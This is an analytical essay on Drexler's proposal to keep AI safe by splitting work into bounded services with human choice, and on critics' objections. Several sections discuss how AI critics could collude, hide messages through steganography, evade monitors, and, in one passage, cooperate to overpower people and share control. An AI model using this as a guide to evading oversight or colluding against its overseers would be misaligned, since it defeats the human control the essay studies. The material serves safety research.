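Drexler divides the work of planning so that the system proposing a plan doesn't judge it or carry it out, rather than relying on the adviser's honesty alone.

Drexler first developed the idea for engineering design. The process that turned the hospital manager's request into software had separate stages for conversation, specification, design, testing and screening. He admits that such a process, seen as a whole, fits the standard description of a dangerous oracle, because it can model the outside world, make plans and talk to people who might carry them out. But he argues that no component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some preferred state of the world.

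Drexler argues that a single AGI agent would be no simpler, because it would have to do the same work. Human engineers designing an aircraft go through much the same stages. Putting the work inside one opaque system would hide the steps without removing any of them. How finely to divide the work is then a practical question that depends partly on how easily engineers can locate a fault.

Language models led him to extend the idea from engineering to large projects in general. In 2023 Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, pointed out that these models produce many different answers to the same prompt, and that users throw most of them away. He proposed organising large tasks around this habit. Suppose a company wants to build a factory:

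1. People state the goal, the budget and the schedule, and several models each write a plan.
2. Other models criticise the plans, compare them and explain the differences.
3. People choose a plan.
4. Task-specific agents carry out its first stage.
5. Independent monitors report on the results, and people revise the plan before the next stage.

Drexler calls such an arrangement an open agency, in contrast to a single agent whose goals and plans are internal to it. A single agent may resist a change to its goals or keep its plan secret. In an open agency, the planning model can be given a new goal through a new prompt, and the plan must exist as a document because a different system has to carry it out. Drexler is describing roles, and the same large model could in principle fill all of them with different prompts. *Role Architectures* states that "choice is a human function", with AI systems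 supplying evaluation and explanation.

Drexler intends the arrangement to work with unreliable models, which usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes. Carrying out a plan in stages limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose the factory will cost £100 million and its plan has a fatal flaw. A company that spends all the money at once loses the full £100 million. If it spends £10 million at a time, and the reviewers have a 50% chance of noticing the flaw at each stage, it loses about £20 million on average. If they have a 10% chance, the average loss is about £65 million. So the protection depends heavily on how well the reviewers understand the work.

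Drexler thinks people can stay in control by concentrating on the proposals. In a comment on the interpretability of such systems, he argues that people need to understand a proposal more than the process that produced it, and that they should readily reject a plan that comes with a poor explanation. Executives treat their staff the same way, without being able to inspect their brains. But a person can understand every sentence of a plan without being able to judge whether it would work, and a clear explanation may leave out the plan's weak point.

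Readers of the 2023 post disagreed about how much of the decision-making people would do. One commenter objected that a system with so many human decisions would be too slow to defend against a hostile AGI. Another replied that AI models could evaluate each plan by checking it against a model of what people prefer. He said the instructions for a project such as surgery with nanomachines could run to terabytes, and people could not check any of them. The first commenter, who had assumed that people would make each decision, then withdrew the objection. Having AI models evaluate the plans would address the speed problem, but it would also remove most of the human choice that was supposed to keep people in control.

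### Participation, guidance and monitoring

In his 2019 report, Drexler answers the problem of speed by distinguishing three kinds of human involvement in research. A person participates by doing some of the work, and everyone else may have to wait for her. She guides by setting objectives and assessing results. She monitors by watching for trouble, for example in the flow of information or the use of resources, so that somebody can step in. Only participation takes place inside the loop in which one result leads to the next. Drexler concludes that developers could fully automate basic AI research and still have people guide and monitor it without slowing it down.

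The argument works best where research has no direct effect on the world. Suppose an automated laboratory produces a new training method every 10 hours, and people need five days to understand one. By the time they object to a method, the laboratory has built 12 more on top of it. If none of these has left the laboratory, people can discard all 13 and lose only some computing. But checking a method before it is used outside still takes five days. Review therefore delays the release of products instead of the research, and that delay will matter to a company racing a competitor.

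Drexler limits his claim, saying that applications that directly affect the world raise different concerns and that many will need extensive human involvement. For the most important of these applications, he also argues that leaders have little reason to give up strategic decisions.

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares in milliseconds, to AI systems, because slower decisions lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and people may disagree about what counts as success. If an AI system can make an excellent strategic decision, it can offer the same decision as one of several options, and the leader gives up little by taking a day to choose. A strategy chosen slowly can still include a fast response. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades,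 and the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

He is probably right that they will want to keep it, but it is less clear whether they will use it. He suggests that a leader under time pressure could scan a list of presumably excellent options and make a quick gut choice. The leader would still have authority, but a gut choice would be unlikely to catch a serious mistake in the list.

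### The AI chief executive

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argues that efficiency would push people out of the role of choosing among AI proposals. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends, or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her. It may then merge the two systems into one that both decides and acts, with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous, and considers it more relevant than other accounts of how AI might go wrong.

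Shah, replying to Ngo online, expected people to stay in the loop for nearly all important decisions, at least until AI had helped to solve problems such as cancer and global poverty. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always follows after checking that they don't lead onto a closed road. He didn't think that companies run entirely by AI would have a great advantage, because the AI would already do most of the thinking in companies that kept people in the loop, and a person would only need to check that its advice made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

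Ngo answered that being in the loop in this sense was irrelevant, because it was equivalent to letting the AI do as it liked while a person stood ready to stop it. People would oversee the AI as boards of directors oversee chief executives today. He also thought chief executives were about the closest humans come to being maximisers, since they pursue a fairly clear measure of success by very broad means, from moving into new countries to influencing politics. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a successful chief executive cares about moral limits or only fears public opinion, and Ngo thought the same could be true of an AI.

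Shah accepted that an AI chief executive would be risky. But he pointed out that people have significantly more control over today's chief executives than they are assumed to have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

The dispute is about how much control people gain from being able to refuse an AI system's proposals. Ngo is right that if people always take a system's advice, it will have the same effects on the world as an agent with the same objective, so calling it an adviser changes little. Shah is right that the power to refuse still gives people some control, since a board that can dismiss its chief executive has some influence over her even in years when it approves everything. But boards can rely on auditors, courts and rival managers whose abilities are similar to the chief executive's, and a driver using Google Maps can see for himself that a road is closed. If only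 another AI system can find the fault in a plan, the person asked to approve it can't tell when to refuse.

### What happened to code review

Software companies already work in something like the way Drexler describes. An AI tool writes a change to a program, and the change goes into a pull request, a proposal that another engineer normally reviews before the company adopts it. The reviewer is an expert, can run tests, and can usually undo a mistake later.

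In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end, its label for AI-written work appeared on about 90% of pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

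| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If the shares and the volume start from about the same date, then for every 100 pull requests at the beginning there were 310 at the end. The number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

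He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature from the same developer. A defender of automated review could say that much of the human review had been unnecessary. However, He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had enthusiastic management and no limit on AI spending, and which did not assign the tools at random.

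After the new target, pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to adoption. Reviewers seem to have taken the AI's code seriously when they looked at it, but there was too much for them to look at all of it.

Human review has thinned at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with a formal human review held at about 80% where there was no trace of AI, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. By June 2026, they were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Part of the drop may only reflect wordier code, since the measure divides by the number of lines.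 But the 80% share held steady even as comments became sparser, so counting approvals is a poor way to find out whether people are still checking.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational similarly said that larger and more numerous pull requests, pressure to produce, and code authors who took little responsibility for their AI's work had added to the burden of review. The study concludes that this burden can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also cites StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of the code.

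Shah hoped that other AI services would make the checking easier. They may, but they also produce more to read. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined software projects that had adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. After the adoption, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

A company makes far fewer strategic decisions than code changes, so its leaders can spend a week on each and need not be overwhelmed by the number of proposals. This partly supports Drexler's case, but a strategy is harder to test than a program, and its faults may take years to appear. Most of its effects also depend on thousands of smaller choices about suppliers, prices, staff and software, which nobody brings to the board. These choices are as numerous as pull requests, and people could lose control of them while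 still formally making every strategic decision.

He and colleagues advise companies to plan how much code they can review as carefully as how much they can write. A company can set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The same advice would suit an open agency. If a hospital's managers can properly examine 20 plans a month, its planning services could send them the 20 that matter most, and no system would act on any other plan with serious consequences. The hospital could then carry out such plans only as fast as its managers could review them. To go faster, it would have to let AI critics decide which plans the managers never see, and rely on those critics being independent of the systems whose plans they judge.

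## Can a set of bounded services act together as an agent?

Curing cancer is far too large a job for one bounded service. In Nate Soares's example, a single superintelligent system given the job might kidnap test subjects and build ever more robotic laboratories at the expense of the rest of life on Earth. Drexler answers that people can divide the job among many services instead of giving it all to one system. But testing each service separately may not reveal what the services will do together. Services that are harmless individually might together pursue a goal as an agent would, or might help one another get past the checks that people rely on.

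### Dividing the work of curing cancer

Drexler divides biomedical research and its applications into four areas. Scientific research covers developing techniques, running experiments and modelling biological systems. Research direction covers allocating resources, managing projects and reviewing competing proposals. Clinical practice involves patients, physicians and health services, while regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups provide oversight. Even one new diagnostic test draws on many distinct skills, so he finds it hard to imagine developers treating the whole field as a single task for one system to learn. He expects AI systems to take over the technical and managerial jobs piece by piece, while people still closely supervise major investments, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. Laws and institutional rules already require this supervision, so he counts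 it as part of the task.

None of the technical services needs the goal of curing cancer. A service that models a protein can stop when it has delivered the model, and one that schedules a trial can stop when the schedule is finished. In Drexler's arrangement, people hold the overall goal, such as the legislators who fund the research and the patients who want treatment.

The service that allocates resources comes closest to holding the goal. Suppose it distributes £1 billion a year. Its developers could give it a bounded task by scoring it on how well its ranking of this year's proposals agrees with an expert panel's. They could instead score it on the number of cancer deaths over the next 20 years. That is closer to what people want, but it rewards the service for anything that lowers the number, including persuading the government to double its budget or regulators to relax their rules.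 Dividing the research among services doesn't determine which score the developers will choose. If they choose agreement with the expert panel, the service may spend years funding respectable proposals that lead nowhere unless a person notices.

Drexler accepts that it is easy to imagine both safe and unsafe arrangements of such services. He expects safety research and practical experience to show developers how to build the safe ones. If they then give up little by making systems safe, he argues, the remaining danger comes mainly from people who choose to build unsafe systems.

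### The service that coordinates the others

Someone or something has to combine the services. Ngo, who doubted that a coordinating service could be kept bounded, also warns in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that it could use the other services for its own ends. CAIS assumes that some combination of services can perform almost any complex task. If so, a coordinator with its own goal could use every service it can call on to pursue that goal. Limits on those services would give little protection, because a chemistry service and a purchasing service would do the same work whatever the coordinator's goal was.

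Shah replied online that a coordinator becomes dangerous if it has a long-term goal, and that services aren't supposed to have one. If a coordinator acquired one anyway, he said, people could still watch which services it called on for which tasks, and limit the information that reached each service. He also said, as Ngo had expected, that developers could build the coordinator itself from bounded services.

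Suppose the cancer project divides its coordination so that one service proposes the next three months' experiments, another assigns laboratories and a third compares the results with the plan. A human committee approves the budget. No service has to run for longer than three months, but the project lasts for years, so each service needs information about earlier work. It gets this from the plan and the records that earlier services left.

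Those records can turn a series of bounded tasks into something like an agent. Developers already build AI agents this way. A language model only turns one text into another, but a program can call it repeatedly, adding each answer and its results to the text for the next call. Each call ends within seconds or minutes, but the goal stays in the text. In the same way, if an early plan for the cancer project includes "secure more laboratories", every later service may carry that aim forward, even though none of them has it as a lasting goal.

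One advantage of keeping the goal in a document rather than inside a trained network is that people can read the document and delete the line. This only works if the services exchange information in a form that people understand, and Ngo doubts that the most capable systems will. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would share the work of understanding such ideas, or how a service that understood them would pass that understanding to one that wrote essays.

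Ngo accepts that an advanced system may consist of modules, but he claims that they will perform much worse if people have to specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it connects to the others. Training often finds better internal arrangements than engineers can design. But if developers let training decide everything, the word "service" means little. Ngo points out that one could then call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the lobes together would be as dangerous as any other agent.

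Language models have weakened this objection somewhat, because they can exchange complicated ideas in ordinary prose. Developers might still switch to a format that people can't read if it worked better.

### Groups without a common goal

According to Drexler, many people in informal discussions of AI safety had assumed that a system of rational agents would behave as a single agent. He calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak". Even if every service satisfies the axioms of rational choice, the group as a whole may not satisfy them.

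For instance, suppose three services vote on which of three drugs, A, B or C, should go to trial. Each has a consistent ranking:

- Service 1 ranks A above B, and B above C.
- Service 2 ranks B above C, and C above A.
- Service 3 ranks C above A, and A above B.

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to assign a higher value to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A. Drexler adds that there is no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, and that rational agents can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

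He also argues that clients benefit when services fail to cooperate. One service can propose a treatment while another looks for faults in it, and the client learns more than if the two had agreed on what to say. The client can also ask a rival service the same question without telling the first. Anyone who treats the services as a single agent assumes that the client can't do this, although it may take only a few minutes.

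These arguments show that a group need not act as an agent, but it still might. The three services' choices cycled because their rankings conflicted. If all three had ranked drug A highest, they would have chosen it every time. Even a group that disagrees about nearly everything can be dangerous because of one shared preference, for example if every member scores better when an auditor is absent.

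Drexler describes how a group of services can also drift towards some of Bostrom's instrumental aims without any member planning it. Customers discard services that break down, so the ones that remain are good at staying in operation. Security services protect software from tampering, competition improves technology, and services gain resources by being useful or by theft and fraud. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. The world economy already has all of them, and he thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the economy has a will.

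The comparison is partly reassuring, because a plant growing towards a window doesn't anticipate the gardener, and a tropism won't lead a set of services to feign obedience until they are strong enough to resist. But a tropism may still be hard to reverse. If thousands of hospitals come to depend on a scheduling service, it will be difficult to switch off, even though it has never acted to protect itself.

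Drexler notes that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures, and says that the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". He expects perverse interactions among services to happen routinely, so researchers would gain experience with them as AI advanced instead of suddenly facing one powerful agent. That experience would help only if the early failures resembled the later ones. He lists the conditions for avoiding harmful agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

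### What makes collusion easier or harder

Collusion among AI systems is cooperation that defeats the checks they were meant to provide on one another. In the cancer project, a service that proposes treatments might hide a fault, and the critics might let it through. Drexler argues that collusion depends on circumstances that developers control. He added the condition on communication to his list of these circumstances in 2022.

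| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems take part | Many systems would have to take part |
| Refusals | The scheme survives some refusals | One refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | The systems share histories and objectives | They differ, or have opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few fixed channels |
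| Repetition | Decisions recur, and all can see past actions | Each system decides once, mostly unobserved |
| Knowledge | All the systems know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge |

Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to prefer the right-hand column. Different systems suggest a wider range of answers, and different critics find more faults. Fixed systems that keep no memory between problems give more stable results. Developers also tend to give each system only the information its task requires.

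Whether adding more critics makes collusion less likely to succeed depends on how many refusals it takes to stop a scheme. Suppose each critic would join a scheme with probability 80%, independently of the others. If a single refusal exposes the scheme, it succeeds 51% of the time with three critics and 11% of the time with ten. If the scheme needs only a majority, its chance of success rises from 90% with three critics to 97% with ten. One reader of Drexler's 2022 version observed that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup, which doesn't need everyone's support. Developers who want additional critics to improve safety therefore have to let any one critic stop a plan, and accept that a mistaken critic will sometimes stop a good one.

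Repetition matters because systems that meet again can return favours. Suppose two services take turns proposing plans and criticising them. If each overlooks the other's faults, both gain 2 points a round. A service that exposes its partner gains 3 points in that round, and then nothing, because the partner stops cooperating. If there is always a probability *p* of another round, continued collusion is worth

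2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2/(1 − *p*).

This is more than 3 when *p* is greater than one third. If no round follows, exposing the partner yields more. Services that can't remember or observe earlier rounds can't make their help depend on past favours, so each round is like the only one for them. Drexler adds that a fixed function cannot negotiate with another system or adapt to its purposes.

But a fixed system may have learned to cooperate during training. If developers train a proposer and a critic together for thousands of rounds, the training itself provides the repetition. Something similar happened in Farquhar and colleagues' lending task, where ordinary training taught a model to signal an applicant's nationality to its own next step through its tone. One model performed both steps, so this was not collusion between separate systems. Still, a narrow, readable channel carried information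 it was meant to exclude, without the model needing to plan or negotiate this.

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent one. Drexler acknowledged in the 2022 discussion that how to train systems against it remained an open question. He suggested that developers could deny systems a shared clock, so that they can't time their actions together. Auditors could also save a copy of a system and run it many times from the same point under altered conditions, to see when its behaviour changes. Another point raised in the discussion was that restricting communication is difficult in practice because companies earn money by connecting their models to the internet.

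### Would superintelligent systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any such arrangement would hold against systems much more intelligent than people. If 20 such systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, each could predict how the others reason and cooperate if it found them likely enough to do the same. He considered it hubris for people to expect to design circumstances that would prevent this, because the systems would think of something the designers hadn't.

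Another participant replied that AI systems with different goals are no more natural allies of one another than of people. Each would want to control the future, and only one could. But such rivals may still have a reason to cooperate in the short term. Suppose two systems face being switched off, which each values at 0. Together they could overpower people and then toss a coin for control. If each values its own control at 1 and its rival's at 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to both, so both prefer it. They would be indifferent only if each regarded its rival's control as being as bad as its own would be good, because then

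0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

Yudkowsky agreed that systems with exactly opposed goals might betray each other, but he thought developers were nowhere near able to set goals so precisely.

People could join a coalition with AI systems too, and some systems may share enough of people's aims to want them in it. Yudkowsky answered that the systems could predict one another's choices but people couldn't predict the systems' choices, so people couldn't make a reliable bargain.

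Drexler replied to Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that general remarks about intelligent entities don't amount to one. He was claiming that some arrangements prevent collusion, contrary to a common belief that none can. An example of a failed arrangement doesn't refute that claim, but another commenter found this standard of proof unhelpful. Developers have to choose among particular arrangements, and knowing that a safe one exists doesn't help them identify it.

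The coin-toss argument also depends on the systems caring about the distant future. A translator whose objective covers only the present text has nothing to gain from the toss. Drexler offers his argument against collusion as a second line of defence, for when some services have acquired harmful goals despite their bounded tasks. In his worst case, isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and decide to cooperate without communicating. He argues that systems able to infer so much would also infer that they faced rivals, specialists and hostile judges unlike themselves, and would recognise that colluding to deceive people was risky or impossible.

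Two of the doubts are harder to answer. One commenter found Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but thought that two superintelligent systems debating before a human judge would almost certainly collude. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system built to catch others lying must understand minds and deception. He would prefer a system that knew only one technical subject, with an alarm that went off if it began to reason about minds at all. Each critic system that Drexler adds for safety has the knowledge that Yudkowsky wants to leave out.

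Yudkowsky was willing to believe that developers could keep weaker AI systems from cooperating, but he asked what anyone would do with those systems before stronger ones arrived, perhaps six months later. Drexler proposed using them for engineering, planning and adversarial testing, so that people could build defences in advance.

### Three critics with one blind spot

Critics can fail together without cooperating. Suppose three of them review every proposed treatment, and each misses 10% of the serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.1% of the serious faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

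Now suppose that 5% of faults lie in a blind spot that all three critics share. Perhaps none of them learned that a certain drug is dangerous for people with a rare kidney disease. They still miss 10% of the other faults independently. With a blind spot of size *s*, a miss rate of *m* elsewhere and *k* critics, the share of faults that gets past everyone is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ.

With these figures, the chance that a fault gets past every critic is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. That is about 50 times the rate for independent critics, and the blind spot accounts for 98% of the faults that get through. Adding seven more critics of the same sort lowers the chance only to 5.0%.

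A worse critic can help more than another good one if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the project adds a critic that misses 40% of faults, both inside and outside the blind spot, independently of the other critics. The share of faults that gets through then falls from 5.1% to about 2.0%. A nurse who has treated patients with the kidney disease might fill this role, despite knowing less pharmacology than the AI critics.

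Developers can easily overlook a blind spot that the critics share. If they test the critics on 20 faults drawn at random, there is a 36% chance that none falls in the blind spot. In practice they will test on faults they already know about, and the critics probably learned about many of those from the same textbooks.

High agreement among critics isn't proof of a shared blind spot either, because accurate critics agree often. Two that each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree in 82% of cases: both are right in 81% and both wrong in 1%. If they actually agree in 90% of cases, their agreement has covered

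(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. A developer should worry about this excess, even though each critic looks good by itself.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies such similarity among language models with a measure called CAPA. It reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In a preliminary analysis, it also finds that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, strengthens the trend. This is a problem for Drexler's plan, because people would want the most capable critics to check a superintelligent proposal. Critics bought from three different companies may also be less independent than they seem.

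Services built on the same foundation model, a model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, start with even more in common. Using one large model for every role in Drexler's open agency would be convenient, but it would lose much of the variety that his conditions against collusion require. In the 2022 discussion, he wrote that designers must, for some purposes, treat several copies as one source of information. In the example above, three copies that made identical mistakes would count as one critic and miss 10% of faults, even without an additional blind spot.

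A reader of the 2022 version raised the related problem that leading language models share a great deal of knowledge, whatever company trained them, because they learn from much of the text ever written. Drexler answered that this weakened only one of his six conditions, and that the others could still prevent collusion. His answer works for collusion but not for shared ignorance, because blocking communication between three critics doesn't teach any of them about the kidney disease.

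### Failures without collusion

Groups of systems can also fail in many ways that involve no deception. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes collusion from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Aligning each system better with its own client doesn't prevent conflict, because the clients may want different things. If two hospitals each have a service that faithfully tries to secure a scarce drug, the services may bid up the price until neither hospital can afford enough of it.

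Errors can also spread from one service to the next. Suppose a treatment plan passes through 20 services, each of which handles it correctly 98% of the time. If any mistake spoils the plan and nobody corrects it along the way, about 67% of plans come out right, even though a developer who tested each service separately would find that all 20 perform well.

In other cases the systems amplify one another's reactions. Suppose that each week every hospital's ordering service checks how much of a drug the other hospitals ordered the week before, treats this as a sign of shortage and orders 20% more. After ten weeks each hospital is ordering more than six times as much as at the start, though the number of patients hasn't changed. Each order is a bounded task, and no service has a goal that extends beyond the week.

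Financial markets have had failures of this type. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices fell sharply and soon recovered. Regulators thought high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash. These programs act much too fast for people to supervise each trade. Others credit them with much of the recovery, and the causes remain disputed. The programs had narrow tasks and didn't need a common plan to move the whole market.

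Hammond and colleagues use the term emergent agency for new goals or capabilities that arise when people combine systems that are harmless on their own. A capability can emerge this way without a goal. For example, one service might publish cancer records with the names removed, while another predicts people's movements from their phones. A third service that matches appointment times with movements could then identify the patients, though neither of the others could do so alone. Emergent goals would be more worrying, because a group with a goal could adapt when people tried to stop it, but none of the failures in the hospital examples requires a group goal.

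That difference affects how people should respond. If a feedback loop is inflating drug orders, a limit on order size will probably stop it, because nothing in the loop is looking for a way around the limit. A group pursuing a goal might split its orders to stay below the limit. Someone watching only the weekly totals would see a problem in both cases, but would have to change the limit and observe the response to tell which kind it was.

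Most AI safety research still concerns a single system, but Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of proposals for safer AI, including Drexler's, implicitly involve many. They recommend testing systems together for dangerous abilities such as manipulation and collusion, simulating large groups, and checking how well the simulations match real use. They also call for secure ways for agents to interact and ways to stabilise networks of agents that keep adapting. Some of the work is legal, because courts will need to decide who is responsible for a harm that no single system caused.

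Testing systems together takes much more work than testing them separately. A project with 50 services has 1,225 pairs of services and 19,600 groups of three, and replacing one service creates 49 new pairs. A small change to one member or connection can greatly alter how a whole network behaves, so developers may learn little about the new arrangement from old tests. They can reduce the number of combinations by letting each service communicate with only a few others, which is also one of Drexler's conditions against collusion. But in the cancer project, this limit could stop a service from sharing an unexpected result with another service that might be able to use it.

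## Do autonomous agents outperform services?

Keeping services apart makes them less effective whenever it stops one from passing something useful to another. If a single autonomous agent avoids this loss, a hospital or an army that relies on one may outperform a rival that uses only services, and few people will follow Drexler's advice for long. Drexler argues that they lose nothing by following it, because an AGI agent offers no compelling advantage.

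### Drexler's case against the AGI agent

Drexler considers two reasons for thinking somebody will inevitably build an AGI agent. Self-improving AI might turn into one almost unavoidably, or an agent might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. His account of automated research is meant to answer the first. In response to the second, he argues that customers care about the scope, quality and reliability of what a system delivers, and about the time, money and effort it requires. He thinks services could do as well as an agent on all of these.

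An autonomous agent would be no simpler than a set of services, because it would have to contain the equivalent of an automated AI laboratory to learn any skill on demand. Its goals would also be harder to set, because they would have to motivate every useful task and nothing else, while the designers of a booking service only have to make it handle bookings correctly.

Separate components also have practical advantages. Suppose a self-driving car misjudges distances in fog. If vision is a separate component, engineers can replace it, test the new one on film of foggy roads and leave the route planner alone. If one network does everything, retraining it on fog may also change how it brakes, so they have to retest the whole system. Drexler adds that developers can control a component's size, the information it receives and what it remembers without understanding its internal workings. They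 can also monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery, but a request for help with making neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

Some critics objected that so many specialised parts would be expensive to develop. Drexler thinks they are picturing a unitary system and imagining the work of dividing it, whereas engineers start with parts and combine them. His description of engineering fit much AI development when he wrote, but it became less accurate soon afterwards, when developers began building on large general models.

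### Customers want the result

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the opposite case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He uses "tool" to mean a system that only classifies, predicts or advises, like the one Karnofsky proposed. He gives separate arguments that agents will beat tools commercially and that they will be more intelligent.

The commercial argument for agents is that people rarely want information for its own sake. A driver who asks for directions would rather be driven, and an investor who asks which share to buy would rather have the profit. An agent gets them these results without the work that a tool would leave to them.

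The person doing that work also slows the process down. Branwen appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps little when another step takes most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make those decisions more than twice as fast.

Better AI strengthens the incentive to remove human checking. Suppose a job takes nine hours of computing and one hour of human checking. Removing the person shortens it from ten hours to nine, which may not be worth the risk. If computing then becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes with the person and a little over five without, so removing the person makes it about 12 times as fast.

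Branwen finds the same pattern in "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and contributed by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

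He accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the commercial pressure to persist. Chess may exaggerate that pressure, because everybody agrees on what counts as winning. A hospital manager also has to decide what her clinic should try to achieve, even if she has a faster program.

The argument is stronger against tools than against services, because a service may act. A self-driving car gives the driver what he wants, and its task still ends when he reaches his destination. A company can therefore remove the person from a process and keep the task bounded, which gives up some human control but doesn't create an AGI agent. The investor is a harder case. Branwen says the investor really wants a machine that keeps producing money, and that wish has no end point. Customers with open-ended wishes have a reason to ask for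 an agent with an open-ended goal.

### Acting in order to learn

Branwen's argument about intelligence would matter even if every customer were happy to approve each step. He claims that systems that choose actions will learn and reason better than systems that don't, because learning involves choices at every level. These include which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on, how to design the network and which experiments to try in the world.

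Choosing examples well can save a great deal of data. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a new material melts, to within a thousandth of the range it can test. With temperatures picked at random, it will need a thousand tests or more. If it always tests the middle of the range that remains, each test halves the range and ten are enough. For simple problems of this kind, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly

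1/ε to log(1/ε).

Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. A record of a robot arm's random movements would probably contain no successful grip, because gripping takes a long sequence of precise movements. But an arm that tries its best guess and builds on the result can make progress. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in the human games.

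Branwen also points out that this has a consequence for safety. Experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of such mistakes. A system that learns only from those records may behave bizarrely outside routine conditions, so a service can be dangerous without having any goal of its own.

Branwen adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can do whatever the tool does, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. But the proof leaves out cost, and people may still choose a less capable tool because it is cheaper.

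Shah replied that separate services can improve cognition too. One service could choose another's training examples while a third redesigned both. The services would keep getting better without any of them becoming an AGI agent. He still agreed with Branwen's conclusion, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services wherever possible.

The reply is good, partly because Branwen counts almost any choice as agency. The system that finds the melting point chooses ten tests and then stops, and AlphaGo's task ends with the game. Both fit Drexler's definition of a service, and he never denied that services can act. Branwen shows that acting helps a system learn, but he doesn't show that having an open-ended goal does.

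The difference between services and autonomous agents narrows when useful experience takes a long time to gather. If a system chooses experiments for a ten-year cancer project, this year's best experiment may yield no treatment but make the next five years' work more informative. Developers who want the system to choose that experiment must reward it for results well beyond the present task, or have someone else judge the experiment's long-term value in advance.

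Language models later provided some evidence for Drexler's view. They acquired wide knowledge mainly by predicting human-written text. When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he took this as confirmation that a system can learn a great deal without striving or acting. Branwen was right that training on actions and rewards adds something, since developers still use reinforcement learning to turn these models into useful assistants, but this training builds on knowledge that came mostly from prediction.

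### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo, who doubted that a coordinating service could stay bounded, sums up his objections as a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are easier to make safe but harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

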